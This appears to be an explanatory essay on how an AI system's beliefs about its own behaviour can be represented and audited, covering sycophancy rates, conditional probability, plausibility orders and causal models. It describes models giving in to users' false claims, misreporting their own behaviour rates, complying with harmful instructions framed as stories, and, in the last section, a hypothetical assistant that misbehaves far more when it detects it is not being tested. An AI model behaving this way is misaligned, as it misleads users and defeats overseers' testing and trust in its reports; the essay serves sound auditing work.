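# How an AI system's beliefs about its own behaviour in other situations can be represented and audited

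## What it means for an AI system to have beliefs about what it would do

An AI system can answer questions about what it would do in other situations. If someone asks a chatbot how often it would drop a correct answer because a user disputed it, the chatbot will usually give a figure. That figure is a *self-prediction*, a stated answer about what the system would do. It may reflect a *conditional self-belief*, which is a degree of belief that the system would do a given thing if a stated condition held. An audit checks such beliefs against the system's behaviour, against its internal activity and against one another.

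People ask these questions mainly because testing behaviour directly takes a lot of work. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out that behavioural tests cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet, and that coverage is worst for long episodes in which a model uses tools or deals with several parties. In one of their tests, the model plays an airline service agent with about 1,300 words of company policy to obey, a simulated customer who keeps pushing for something the policy forbids, and a reservation database that the model can change. Each task took eight episodes of up to 40 steps. In another test with long episodes, they had to cap the number of scenarios, by default at 50. A self-prediction takes one short prompt. If such answers were trustworthy, a developer could use them wherever staging the situation takes too much work, but the ones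 Blandfort and Pawar collected were weak guides to behaviour.

### The model as a policy

Most of the systems that researchers have questioned in this way are language models. A language model, as Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units with a numerical *weight* on each connection. It takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. *Sampling* means drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating until the response is complete. Developers first set the weights by training the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on narrower material, such as examples of good conversation, which changes the weights and therefore the model's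 behaviour. *Activations* are the numbers that the units take on while the network processes a particular text, so they vary with the input while the weights stay the same.

The *context*, written c, is everything the model receives before it responds: the user's messages, its own earlier replies, the results of any tools it has called, and the *system prompt*, a standing instruction that the operator places ahead of the conversation. The *policy*, written π(a|c), is the rule that gives the probability of each output a in each full context c. For a response made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, that probability is a product of next-token probabilities:

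π(a|c) = p(t₁|c) × p(t₂|c, t₁) × … × p(tₙ|c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same notation, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next word. It distinguishes the policy from the parameters (the weights) that produce it, and defines "policy introspection" as forming accurate, decision-relevant beliefs about one's own policy. The policy also includes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens, so the same weights can behave differently at different temperatures.

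An AI system's policy is distinct from its beliefs about that policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates a disposition with the sentence "Corina runs a six-minute mile", which can be true while Corina is asleep. She might not believe it, though, if she has never timed herself. Similarly, a model can have a stable tendency to do something but have no belief, or a false one, about how often it does it.

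### An assistant that gives way

An assistant might sometimes abandon a correct answer when the user pushes back, and might do so more often when the user claims to be an expert. Researchers call the general tendency *sycophancy*. Blandfort and Pawar measure it with multiple-choice exam questions. The model answers, the user insists that a different option is right, and the testers count how many initially correct answers the model gives up.

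If a behaviour appears in k of n sampled responses, its *behaviour rate* in that situation is k/n. This rate estimates the probability that the policy gives to the behaviour, averaged over the contexts that make up the situation. The estimate can be rough. Blandfort and Pawar used 20 questions per exam subject, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points if the true probability is 20%, and a larger one after excluding questions that the model initially got wrong. A self-prediction of 15% could therefore be consistent with a measured rate of 25%.

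The behaviour also needs an exact description, so that the prediction and the measurement refer to the same thing. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) notes that the usual "flip rate" counts both cases where a model corrects its own mistake and cases where it gives in. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) avoids this problem by starting with the questions a model answers correctly when the prompt contains no opinion. Its sycophancy rate is the share of those questions that the model gets wrong when the prompt includes a user's incorrect opinion.

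How often a model gives in to a user also depends on when the user makes the false claim. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials with five models and 500 medical questions, with every condition sampled ten times. The models endorsed the false claim in 2.53% of trials when it came with the question, but in 6.99% when it came as a challenge to a correct answer they had already given. Fake sources raised the rate when the claim came with the question and lowered it when the claim came as a challenge. The choice of questions affected the rate more than the choice of model did. So "how often do you give in to users?" has no single right answer unless the situation is specified, and a model that gets it "wrong" may have been answering about a different situation.

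In Ping and colleagues' trials, models gave in more often to users who claimed expertise. After a correct first answer, they gave in to 5.05% of challenges from supposed laypeople and 9.01% from supposed physicians. The gap varied a lot between models. For Qwen3-235B the two rates were 0.87% and 5.08%, while GPT-OSS-120B rarely gave in to either group (0.33% and 0.50%). Seo and colleagues, using 14 models and 42,000 factual questions, found that changing the user's claimed expertise had almost no effect, moving accuracy by at most 0.02.

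One possible reason is that models respond more to recognised social roles than to descriptions of skill. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) offers this explanation for an earlier null result. It would also fit here, because Seo and colleagues' wording, "I am an expert in this area", names no profession. But *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a "field expert" framing did make models yield more on economics questions, and that the pattern differed from model to model. The experiments also differ in subject matter and in the form of the challenge, so the explanation is a guess for now. Whether a particular assistant defers to experts needs to be measured each time, and the assistant itself could easily be mistaken about it.

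### A working sense of "belief"

Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, but auditors can proceed without settling the question by using "belief" in a modest, functional sense, to mean a state that guides a system's answers and actions and that can be true or false. This sense comes from functionalism, which defines mental states by their causes and effects rather than by what they are made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to a hard drive, which can be plastic or steel as long as it does a hard drive's job. Of the typical effects of belief it lists, two matter most to an auditor: beliefs combine with desires to produce action, and they produce assertions in conditions that favour sincerity. Beliefs differ from desires in that they can be true or false, so a person with a false belief has made a mistake, unlike a person with an unfulfilled desire.

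Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, extends propositional attitudes beyond humans to "generalized propositional attitudes", which include even a thermostat's representation of the temperature. The wider term makes it possible to describe a system's models of the world, goals and probabilities without first deciding whether it has a mind. Two of the attitudes he defines are useful for self-prediction. *Credence* is degree of belief, expressed as a subjective probability, such as 0.25 for rain. *Supposition* is taking something to be the case in order to reason about what would follow. A conditional self-belief combines the two, as in a model's credence that it would change its answer, on the supposition that a physician disputes it. Chalmers also separates active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, which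 it would encode in its weights.

An AI system can have beliefs in this sense whether or not it is conscious, because a state can guide the system's answers and be wrong about the world even if the system experiences nothing.

Does the functional sense fit language models in practice? Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put this to the test. They gave nine models cases with an unknown fact in them, for instance whether a given player in a game of Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and asked 16 different things about each case: a probability, a rating, a vote, bets at various odds. Then they supposed that a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision j the assumed link was

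logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The positive slope means that a stronger belief always makes the matching action likelier. If no such belief existed, a z inferred from some of the responses would be useless for predicting the rest. For the most capable models it predicted them well: it put held-out responses in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse.

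That is good evidence that talk of belief is useful for capable models, but it leaves a large gap here because all the unknowns lay outside the model. Smolin and Wilder did not ask whether a single degree of belief about *the model's own conduct* makes its answers consistent in the same way. It might not, because Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate of behaviour across many contexts exists only in the weights, as what the model would do if run repeatedly, and that no single pass through the network represents it. If so, the model cannot look up its own rate and may base its answer on what it has learned about AI assistants in general. The result could still be a belief in the functional sense, though one with a poor source.

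Millière and Buckner review wider doubts that philosophers have raised. Answers that change with the wording of the prompt are evidence against stable beliefs. A model's stated confidence depends partly on random sampling, and the probability of a string of tokens is not the same as credence in what the string means. Smolin and Wilder's method partly addresses these doubts by treating each response as a noisy measurement of the belief and pooling many responses. They also found that some of the variation is real, not just measurement noise. When they let a model reason about a case several times and then asked for a probability, about half the variation in its answers for a given case came from differences in the reasoning it had just produced. A belief can therefore belong to one conversation and not to the model as a whole, so an auditor who asks once, in one conversation, learns less about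 the model than the answer suggests.

### Three faults an audit can find

How often a system behaves a certain way in a situation, how often it believes it would, and what it says when asked are three different things. In the basic form of their question, Blandfort and Pawar ask a model "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" behave in a given way, and it must answer with a whole number from 0 to 100. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would give in to pushback, it answered 0% for every exam subject.

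The table shows stated rates beside the rates measured for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B in Ping and colleagues' trials. The stated rates are invented for illustration, but the column of zeros is copied from Llama's reply.

| Who disputes the correct answer | Measured rate | Stated: flat denial | Stated: blind to the user's role | Stated: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 9.78% | 0% | 15% | 10% |
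| Physician | 20.81% | 0% | 15% | 21% |

The simplest fault is that **the belief is false**. A model might sincerely believe that every user has a 15% chance of talking it out of a correct answer. This estimate is off by only five or six points in each row, but it misses that claiming to be a physician doubles the chance, which is what an operator of a medical assistant would most want to know.

**The statement may also misreport the belief.** A model might answer 0% when its other responses all fit a belief nearer 20%. Nobody can tell this apart from a false belief by looking at the number alone. The evidence has to come from other behaviour, for example if the same model, given the choice, regularly asks for a second opinion before it lets a physician overrule it. Blandfort and Pawar tried to prevent misreporting by adding a request that the model answer with how it would actually act and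 not with what the questioner might want to hear. A false belief and a misreport can also cancel out. A model that believes its rate is 30% but lowers its answer to 21% will look perfectly accurate if its actual rate is 21%.

Finally, **the beliefs may contradict one another**. Suppose a model estimates its rate at 5% with laypeople, 10% with physicians, and 20% with users who are one or the other. The third rate must lie between the first two, so an auditor can tell that at least one estimate is wrong without testing the model in any disputes. Contradictory statements do not prove contradictory beliefs, since one of the statements may misreport what the model believes. Consistency alone is also weak evidence that the beliefs are true. If the model in the table estimated all three rates at zero, its estimates would be consistent but all false.

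An audit that can catch all three faults has five steps. The auditor first *represents* the belief by specifying the behaviour, the condition and everything in the context that stays the same, and by writing the belief in a form that has definite consequences. The auditor then *elicits* the belief with several wordings and repeated samples, using choices as well as direct questions where possible. The third step is to *compare* the answers with behaviour rates from the same situations, allowing for sampling error in both. The fourth is to *check* whether the answers are coherent with one another, which is possible even for situations that are impractical to stage. Finally, the auditor *examines the activations* for a state that represents the belief and affects what the model says and does. This is the most direct way to find out whether a wrong answer came from a wrong belief or from a failure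 to report a correct one.

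## Conditional probabilities and plausibility orders as representations of such beliefs

To check a conditional self-belief, an auditor first has to write it down, most naturally as an English sentence such as "if a physician disputes my answer, I will give in". Philosophers and logicians have studied such sentences for about a century and have found that they do not behave like ordinary statements with probabilities of their own, so an auditor who treats them as ordinary statements can end up recording nonsense.

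### The Ramsey test

The usual starting point is Ramsey's 1929 essay *General Propositions and Causality*. Ramsey argued that laws of nature are rules that people judge by, of the form "if I meet an F I shall regard it as a G". He also wrote that when two people argue over "if p, then q?" and neither is sure about p, they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*).

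Later philosophers turned this remark into a procedure, the *Ramsey test*. To judge "if c, I would do a", a system supposes c, adjusts its other beliefs as little as c requires, and checks whether it then accepts that it does a. For example, a model that supposes that a physician is disputing its answer has to drop any belief that the user is a schoolchild. It can keep its beliefs about the medical question, except to the extent that a physician's disagreement is evidence against them.

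Ramsey added that the two people are fixing their degree of belief in q given p. This gives the test a numerical form, the conditional probability:

P(a|c) = P(a ∧ c) / P(c), provided that P(c) > 0

P(a|c) is the system's degree of belief that it would take action a in context c, and π(a|c) is the probability that its policy takes that action. If c is a full context and the system knows its own policy, then P(a|c) = π(a|c). If it is unsure which policy it has, P(a|c) is an average of π(a|c) over the policies it considers possible. So a system that answers 20% could be sure that its rate is 20%, or it could think its rate is equally likely to be 0% or 40%.

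Take the accurate model from the earlier table, which expected to give in to 10% of laypeople and 21% of physicians, and suppose that it expects equal numbers of each. Out of 1,000 disputes it expects the following:

| | Gives in | Holds its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 105 | 395 |
| Layperson | 50 | 450 |

Its conditional probability of giving in, given a physician, is 105/500, or 21%.

The sentence "if a physician disputes my answer, I will give in" can also be read as the *material conditional* of elementary logic, in which "if c then a" is true whenever c is false or a is true. On that reading, the sentence is true in all 500 disputes with laypeople and in 105 with physicians, so its probability is 60.5%. If only one user in a hundred were a physician, the probability would rise to over 99%, because the sentence is true whenever the user is not a physician. The material conditional's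 probability is never lower than the conditional probability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and it can be much higher for rare conditions, which are often the ones an auditor cares about.

Supposing c also differs from being told c. A model might be confident that, if someone were secretly testing it, it would not notice. If an auditor checked this by writing "you are being secretly tested" in the prompt, the model would know about the test, but its prediction could still be correct. The auditor has to make the condition true without telling the model, unless the condition is that the model is told something.

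### Why the conditional cannot be an ordinary proposition

Ernest Adams proposed in the 1960s that people find a simple conditional assertable to the degree that its consequent is probable given its antecedent. Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, went further by introducing a conditional proposition, written here as c→a, whose probability equals P(a|c). If such a proposition existed, an auditor could store conditional self-beliefs alongside the system's other beliefs, and could negate them, join them with "and", or put one inside another.

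Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, showed that P(c→a) = P(a|c) cannot hold in general. His four-line proof assumes that the equality holds in every belief state a reasonable system can reach, including those it reaches by learning something. It also assumes that the system considers both c ∧ a and c ∧ ¬a possible, where ¬ means "not".

1. P(c→a) = P(c→a|a)P(a) + P(c→a|¬a)P(¬a). This holds for any proposition whatever, since either a is true or ¬a is.
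2. P(c→a|a) = P(a|c ∧ a) = 1. After learning a, the system's degrees of belief become P(·|a). The assumption covers this new state too, so the system's credence in c→a must equal its new credence in a given c, and that is 1 because it has already learned a.
3. P(c→a|¬a) = P(a|c ∧ ¬a) = 0, by the same reasoning after learning ¬a.
4. P(c→a) = 1 × P(a) + 0 × P(¬a) = P(a).

Since P(c→a) was supposed to equal P(a|c), it follows that P(a|c) = P(a), so the condition makes no difference to the probability of the act. In the example, the model gives in during 155 of the 1,000 disputes, so P(a) is 15.5%, but P(a|c) is 21%. The assumption can hold only if, according to the model's beliefs, the user's profession is irrelevant to whether the model gives in. Philosophers call this a *triviality result* because the proposal holds only in cases too simple to be of interest.

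Critics have mostly objected to the steps where the system learns something. One objection is that ¬a is too unspecific to be anyone's total evidence. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, derived a similar result for a system that only ever learns which member of some finite list of exclusive possibilities is true. Another objection is that a sensible system never becomes completely certain of its evidence. Lewis showed that the same problem arises when the probability of the evidence rises only part of the way. The one option he left open is to let the meaning of "→" change with the belief state. Bacon (2014), in *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*, worked out a consistent theory of this kind, in which the proposition that an "if" sentence expresses depends on the evidence salient in the context. This may well be right about English, but it is little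 help in an audit, because the same recorded sentence could express different propositions in two conversations that the auditor wants to compare.

A counting argument by Alan Hájek, also presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not involve learning. A *possible world* is a complete way that things might be, and a proposition corresponds to the set of worlds where it is true. With three worlds of probability 1/3 each, every proposition has probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. But the probability of the first world, given that either the first or the second is actual, is 1/2. No proposition has that probability, so none can be a conditional whose probability equals this conditional probability.

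The yes-or-no version of the Ramsey test leads to a similar problem. In the standard theory of belief revision, known as AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, a belief state is a set of sentences closed under logic, and learning something compatible with the set never removes anything from it. Gärdenfors showed that this conflicts with the Ramsey test if accepted conditionals are themselves members of the set. Suppose a model is undecided between holding its answer, giving in, and asking for a source, and can do only one of these. If it learned "I hold or I give in", it would accept "if I don't hold, I give in". If it learned "I hold or I ask", it would accept "if I don't hold, I ask". Learning "I hold" would teach it both of these "or" statements, and because nothing is removed, it would have to accept both conditionals. Supposing that it does not hold, it would then have to conclude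 that it both gives in and asks, which is impossible. Isaac Levi concluded that conditionals are not objects of belief, and that a person can accept one without adding it to the set of things they believe true.

It is safest for an auditor to record a conditional self-belief as a pair with a number attached, such as 0.21 for (a physician disputes the answer, the model gives in). The auditor can compare this number with a behaviour rate and combine it with other entries by the rules for conditional probability, but should not treat the pair as a sentence that can be used anywhere other sentences can. Edgington (1986) rejects truth conditions for indicative conditionals and extends this to counterfactual ones ("if a physician had disputed it, I would have given in"), so the advice applies to both.

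A third truth value lets an auditor keep conditionals as sentences, but makes them hard to combine. In a proposal by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, "if c, a" is true when c and a are both true, false when c is true and a is false, and void when c is false, like a bet that lapses. The probability that it is true, given that it is not void, is then P(a|c). But an auditor might want to record "if the user is a physician I give in, and if not I hold". One half of that sentence is always void, so, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out, the whole could never be true. Counting an "and" sentence as true when one half is true and the other void would solve this, but then adding any logical truth to a conditional ("and either it is raining or it isn't") turns it into a material conditional. Pairs avoid both problems. The auditor enters 0.21 for giving in to physicians and 0.90 for holding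 against laypeople. If the combination matters, the auditor can add a new pair whose condition is that both disputes occur, in separate conversations. A model that is certain of its rates should assign this pair 0.21 × 0.90, or about 0.19.

Asking a language model "how likely is it that you would give in, in this situation?" is safer than asking how likely it is that an "if" sentence is true, because the answer to the second question may not match the conditional probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments have found that people's probability for an "if" sentence matches the conditional probability when the condition makes the outcome more likely, but not when it makes no difference. Sikorski (2022), in *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals*, argues that the evidence for equating the two is generally weaker than it seemed.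 Language models learned from human writing and could have picked up the same habit, though that is only a guess.

### Conditions with probability zero

Suppose an assistant is certain that no operator will ever tell it to harm the user, and an auditor asks what it would do if one did. If c is the event that an operator does so and a is the assistant's action, then P(c) = 0 and the formula for P(a|c) divides by zero. The question still makes sense, as in Stalnaker's example of someone who knows that Kennedy was assassinated but thinks it highly probable that he would otherwise have won the 1964 election.

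The formula can fail in practice even when a system gives such a condition a probability above zero. A model that must answer with a whole number from 0 to 100 will report a tiny but sensible credence in the harmful instruction as 0. It will also report 0 for the chance of the instruction *and* a refusal, so the auditor is left with 0/0 and cannot recover the conditional probability. This problem remains even if a reasonable system should never give such a condition a probability of exactly zero, which Lewis was willing to grant for ordinary people because they can always have mistaken their evidence.

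A better approach is to take conditional probability as basic and drop the definition by division. The result is a *conditional probability space*, or Popper–Rényi space, after the philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, give the axioms for a finite set of worlds. A function μ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of sets of worlds, and for all sets X, Y and Z:

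1. μ(X|X) = 1.
2. If X and Y have no world in common, then μ(X ∪ Y|Z) = μ(X|Z) + μ(Y|Z), unless Z is empty or μ(·|Z) gives every set the value 1.
3. μ(X ∩ Y|Z) = μ(X|Y ∩ Z) × μ(Y|Z).

When Z is the set W of all worlds, the third axiom becomes μ(X ∩ Y|W) = μ(X|Y) × μ(Y|W). If Y has positive probability, dividing both sides by μ(Y|W) gives the ordinary formula for conditional probability. If Y has probability zero, the equation becomes 0 = μ(X|Y) × 0, which every value of μ(X|Y) satisfies. The assistant can therefore give 0.97 as its probability of refusing a harmful instruction if it receives one, even if it is certain that the instruction will never come.

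The axioms still constrain how such answers fit together. Suppose the assistant thinks that, if someone told it to harm the user, the instruction would come from the operator with probability 0.8 and from a tool result with probability 0.2. It expects to refuse 90% of the time if the instruction comes from the operator and 95% of the time if it comes from a tool result. Then its overall probability of refusing such an instruction must be 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.91. If it answers 0.99, the auditor can tell that at least one of its numbers is wrong without staging a harmful instruction.

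Ramírez Abarca and Broersen note that a function that gives everything the value 1 on every zero-probability condition also satisfies the axioms. A system with these beliefs would be certain, given such a condition, both that it would refuse the harmful instruction and that it would comply. The axioms therefore permit sensible beliefs about these conditions but do not guarantee them. An auditor can screen for this problem by asking for the probabilities of the act and its opposite in separate conversations, since the two answers should add up to 1.

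Some theories instead give remote possibilities infinitely small probabilities. Others rank several probability measures by importance and use the first one that gives the condition a probability above zero.

### Plausibility orders

*Doxastic logic*, the logic of belief, offers a representation that does without numbers. Its main tool for conditional belief is the *plausibility model*. Andersen, Bolander and colleagues (2016), in *Bisimulation and expressivity for conditional belief, degrees of belief, and safe belief*, define it as a set of worlds, a list of which basic statements are true in each world, and, for each agent, an order that ranks worlds from most to least plausible. Ties are allowed. Within the worlds that an agent can compare, any non-empty group must have at least one most plausible member. The agent believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible worlds, and conditional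 belief works the same way after setting aside the worlds where the condition fails:

B(a|c) holds if a is true in all of the most plausible c-worlds.

Four worlds are enough to show how this works. Suppose an assistant ranks them as follows, with 1 the most plausible:

| Rank | Told to harm the user? | As part of a story? | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Helps as usual |
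| 2 | Yes | No | Refuses |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Complies |
| 4 | Yes | No | Complies |

The assistant believes that nobody will tell it to harm the user, because nobody does so in world 1, the most plausible world. Asked what it would do if someone did, it considers the most plausible of the remaining worlds. This is world 2, so it believes that it would refuse. If the auditor adds that the instruction comes as part of a story, only world 3 fits, and the assistant believes that it would comply. The two answers are consistent, because a conditional belief can reverse when someone adds a detail to the condition. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a reassuring answer to a general question also holds for special cases.

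The lowest world matters too. Suppose the auditor says, "Imagine that someone told you to harm the user and you complied. What happened?" Worlds 3 and 4 both fit, but world 3 is more plausible, so in that case the assistant believes that the instruction was part of a story. An auditor can therefore use an order over worlds to work back from an act to the circumstances the assistant would believe led to it, and may learn about a weak spot that nobody thought to ask about directly.

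According to Boutilier's *The Probability of a Possibility* (1993), every plausibility ranking of all the worlds yields a way of revising beliefs that obeys the AGM rules, and every such way of revising comes from some ranking. The ranking gives a precise meaning to the Ramsey test's "as little as needed", which is that the system moves only to the most plausible worlds that fit the condition. This approach avoids Gärdenfors's problem because it treats conditionals as facts about the ranking, not as members of the set of beliefs.

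The order cannot express a rate. If plain refusal and plain compliance (worlds 2 and 4) were tied, the assistant would believe neither that it would refuse nor that it would comply, and the order would not distinguish a 50% chance of refusal from a 95% chance. Boutilier solves this by attaching a weight to each world and comparing weights only between worlds of the same rank. If the tied worlds have weights 95 and 5, the assistant's probability of refusing a plain harmful instruction is 95%, while its probability of receiving one remains zero. When the condition has positive probability, the method gives the same results as ordinary conditional probability. Ranks with weights also satisfy the Popper–Rényi axioms, so starting from probabilities and starting from an order can lead to the same representation.

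### Conditions that the system knows are false

So far the strange condition has been somewhere in the order, though far down. Many audit questions instead pose a condition that the model can see is false. Suppose a model's system prompt contains one line about being concise, and an auditor asks, "What would you do if your system prompt had told you to defer to physicians?" The model can read its prompt and see that it contains no such instruction. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, say that the standard definition of conditional belief is not well suited to such cases. The order covers only the worlds that the agent's information leaves open. If the condition c holds in none of these worlds, there are no most plausible c-worlds, so any statement a is vacuously true in all of them. The model would then believe both that it would defer and that it would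 not, which is the same degenerate result that the Popper–Rényi axioms failed to rule out.

Bozdag and Roy add a *selection function* f, which takes a condition c and the actual world w and returns a world f(c, w) from which to judge the condition. B(a|c) then holds at w if a is true in the most plausible c-worlds among those that the agent would consider open at f(c, w). Bozdag and Roy study what makes a fact public, and they read the operator as "has a reason to believe", but the selection function works equally well for self-prediction. They mention two optional constraints. The condition should be true in the selected world, and if the condition is already true in the actual world, the function should select the actual world. The function they build for their own puzzle meets only the first constraint.

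This leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the world. For the question about physicians, one selection function might return a world with the same system prompt plus one extra line. Another might return the most typical deployment in which that line appears, perhaps a hospital's assistant with two pages of medical instructions. A model could correctly predict that it would defer in the hospital and hold firm in the other case, so both answers are right unless the auditor says what stays the same. Adding only that line and leaving the rest alone is an *intervention*, for which causal models provide exact rules.

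Two readings of a condition can give very different probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Edgington, in which someone draws at random from 100 straws, of which 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. The problem is to find the probability that the straw is shorter than 15 cm if it is longer than 10 cm. Conditional probability considers only the ten straws longer than 10 cm, of which one is shorter than 15 cm, and gives 1/10. A rule that Lewis called *imaging* instead moves the probability of each case that fails the condition to the most similar case that meets it. The 90 short straws then count as 11 cm straws, which gives 91/100. An AI system may reason in the first way when a question says "given that your prompt contains this line", and in the second when it says "if your prompt had contained this line".

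### What each representation can express

| Representation | What it can record | What it cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional probability | Rates, and differences between rates | Anything about conditions with probability zero |
| Popper–Rényi space | Rates on every condition, including zero-probability ones | Whether 20% is a rate the system is sure of or an average of guesses |
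| Plausibility order | Yes-or-no beliefs about surprising conditions, and how extra details reverse them | Rates, such as 10% against 21% |
| Order with weights | Both rates and surprising conditions | Conditions that the system's information rules out |
| Order with a selection function | Yes-or-no beliefs about conditions the system knows are false | Rates, unless it has weights too |

Most audits of language models need numerical probabilities. A plausibility order gives the same result, "would hold", for a model that gives in to 10% of laypeople and one that gives in to 21% of physicians, so it omits the twofold difference between them. Plausibility orders are more useful when the auditor wants to know which circumstances would reverse a commitment, and when asking for exact percentages would only produce false precision.

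Another limitation of plausibility models, which Belardinelli and Zhang (2026) point out in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, is that an agent who believes something always believes that it believes it. In the version they discuss, this is because the agent's beliefs depend on the order as a whole, so they are the same in every world, including the ones the agent finds most plausible. Such a model cannot describe an employer who sincerely professes to believe in equality but whose hiring shows a belief that one gender is better qualified. Nor could it describe an assistant whose choices all fit the belief that it gives in to physicians, but which sincerely believes that it has no such belief. An auditor who uses a plausibility order should therefore keep separate records of the beliefs that the system's choices imply and the beliefs that the system thinks it has.

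Belardinelli and Zhang also show that plausibility models cannot capture the effect of a hedged remark. If someone tells an assistant "you might give in to physicians", the assistant may naturally become unsure that it would resist them, without forming any new factual belief. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that, in a precise sense, no standard update on a plausibility order produces this change, and propose a different operation on models without such an order.

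### Partly described situations

All of these representations share a difficulty that comes from how the condition is described, not from the logic. A policy is defined on *full* contexts, but an auditor's question almost never specifies one. For example, "If a physician disputes your answer" fits an enormous number of contexts, which differ in medical topic, tone, system prompt and earlier conversation.

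Call the description D, and let ν(c|D) be the share of each full context c among the contexts that fit D. The behaviour rate for the description is then

r(a|D) = Σ ν(c|D) × π(a|c)

where the sum runs over all contexts that fit D. The policy supplies π, but nothing in the policy supplies ν. A partly described situation therefore has no single behaviour rate until somebody chooses a distribution over contexts. The auditor chooses one by putting together a test set. The model, in effect, chooses another when it imagines the situation. A conditional probability P(a|D) hides this choice, because the system's own expectations about which contexts are common are already inside the number.

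Ping and colleagues' rates for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, 9.78% with laypeople and 20.81% with physicians, show how much can depend on it. Suppose an auditor asks how often the model gives in when "a user" disputes a correct answer, and that the model knows both rates exactly and nothing else about the context matters.

| Share of physicians among the users | Behaviour rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% |
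| 50% | 15.3% |
| 90% | 19.7% |

If the auditor's test set has 10% physicians but the model assumes half, the model will answer 15.3% and the auditor will measure 10.9%. The auditor will then penalize the model for an error of more than four points, even though the model knows its own policy perfectly.

It is possible to separate the two sources of disagreement. Write π̂ for the policy that the model believes it has, ν_M for the distribution of contexts that it has in mind, and ν_A for the auditor's. Then

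stated rate − behaviour rate = Σ ν_M(c|D) × [π̂(a|c) − π(a|c)] + Σ [ν_M(c|D) − ν_A(c|D)] × π(a|c)

The first sum is the model's error about its own behaviour, averaged over the contexts it assumes. The second is the effect of assuming different contexts from those in the auditor's test set. In the example, the first sum is zero and the second accounts for the whole gap. The two sums can also cancel. Suppose a model believes it gives in to 6% of laypeople and 15.8% of physicians, and assumes equal numbers of each. It will answer 10.9%, which matches its actual rate on the auditor's test set, even though it underestimates how often it gives in to each group.

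A vague question is still useful, because whatever the mixture of contexts, the rate must lie between the lowest and highest rates among those that fit the description. In this simplified case, answers of 0% and 40% are both wrong on every reading. For real descriptions the range is wider because many more features vary, and an auditor who has measured only a few contexts will not know its exact limits.

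The most reliable solution is to show the model full contexts from the test set one at a time, ask about each, and average its answers in the same proportions as the measurements, so that the predicted and measured rates use the same ν. If this takes too many questions, the auditor can state the mixture ("nine in ten of these users say they have no medical training") or show a few randomly chosen test contexts. The auditor can also ask the model to describe the cases it had in mind, though that adds another self-report which may be wrong. Blandfort and Pawar's wording, "Out of 100 situations like this", is suited to eliciting a rate over a collection of cases, which is the right kind of quantity, but the model still has to guess which situations count as similar.

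## Causal models of what the system would do under a changed instruction

Suppose an auditor notices that an assistant rarely misbehaves when its prompt contains the line "no one is monitoring". The line may improve its behaviour, or testers may put the line in most of their tests and the assistant may behave well in tests for some other reason. The conditional probability of misbehaviour given the line could be the same in both cases, so the auditor cannot use it to predict what would happen if someone added the line to a prompt. That prediction requires a causal model, which records what influences what.

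### Seeing the line and adding the line

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, define a *structural causal model* with two kinds of variable. *Exogenous* variables represent background facts that the model doesn't explain, and they contain all the randomness. The other variables are *endogenous*. Each one's value is a deterministic function of its direct causes and its own exogenous variable, so the exogenous variables together determine the values of all the others. No variable may cause itself, even indirectly.

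Take an assistant for which half of all contexts are tests. The line appears in 80% of tests and 10% of real use. The assistant misbehaves in 2% of tests and 20% of real use, whatever the line says, because it responds to other clues that a context is a test, such as made-up customer names. If U₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the causal model is:

- Test: yes if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise real use.
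- Line: present if U₂ < 0.8 in a test, or if U₂ < 0.1 in real use.
- Misbehaviour: yes if U₃ < 0.02 in a test, or if U₃ < 0.20 in real use.

In 1,000 contexts this gives, on average:

| | Line present | Line absent |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 400 contexts, 8 with misbehaviour | 100 contexts, 2 with misbehaviour |
| Real use | 50 contexts, 10 with misbehaviour | 450 contexts, 90 with misbehaviour |

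An auditor who reads the logs finds misbehaviour in 18 of the 450 contexts with the line and in 92 of the 550 without it:

P(misbehave | line seen) = 4%

P(misbehave | no line) = 16.7%

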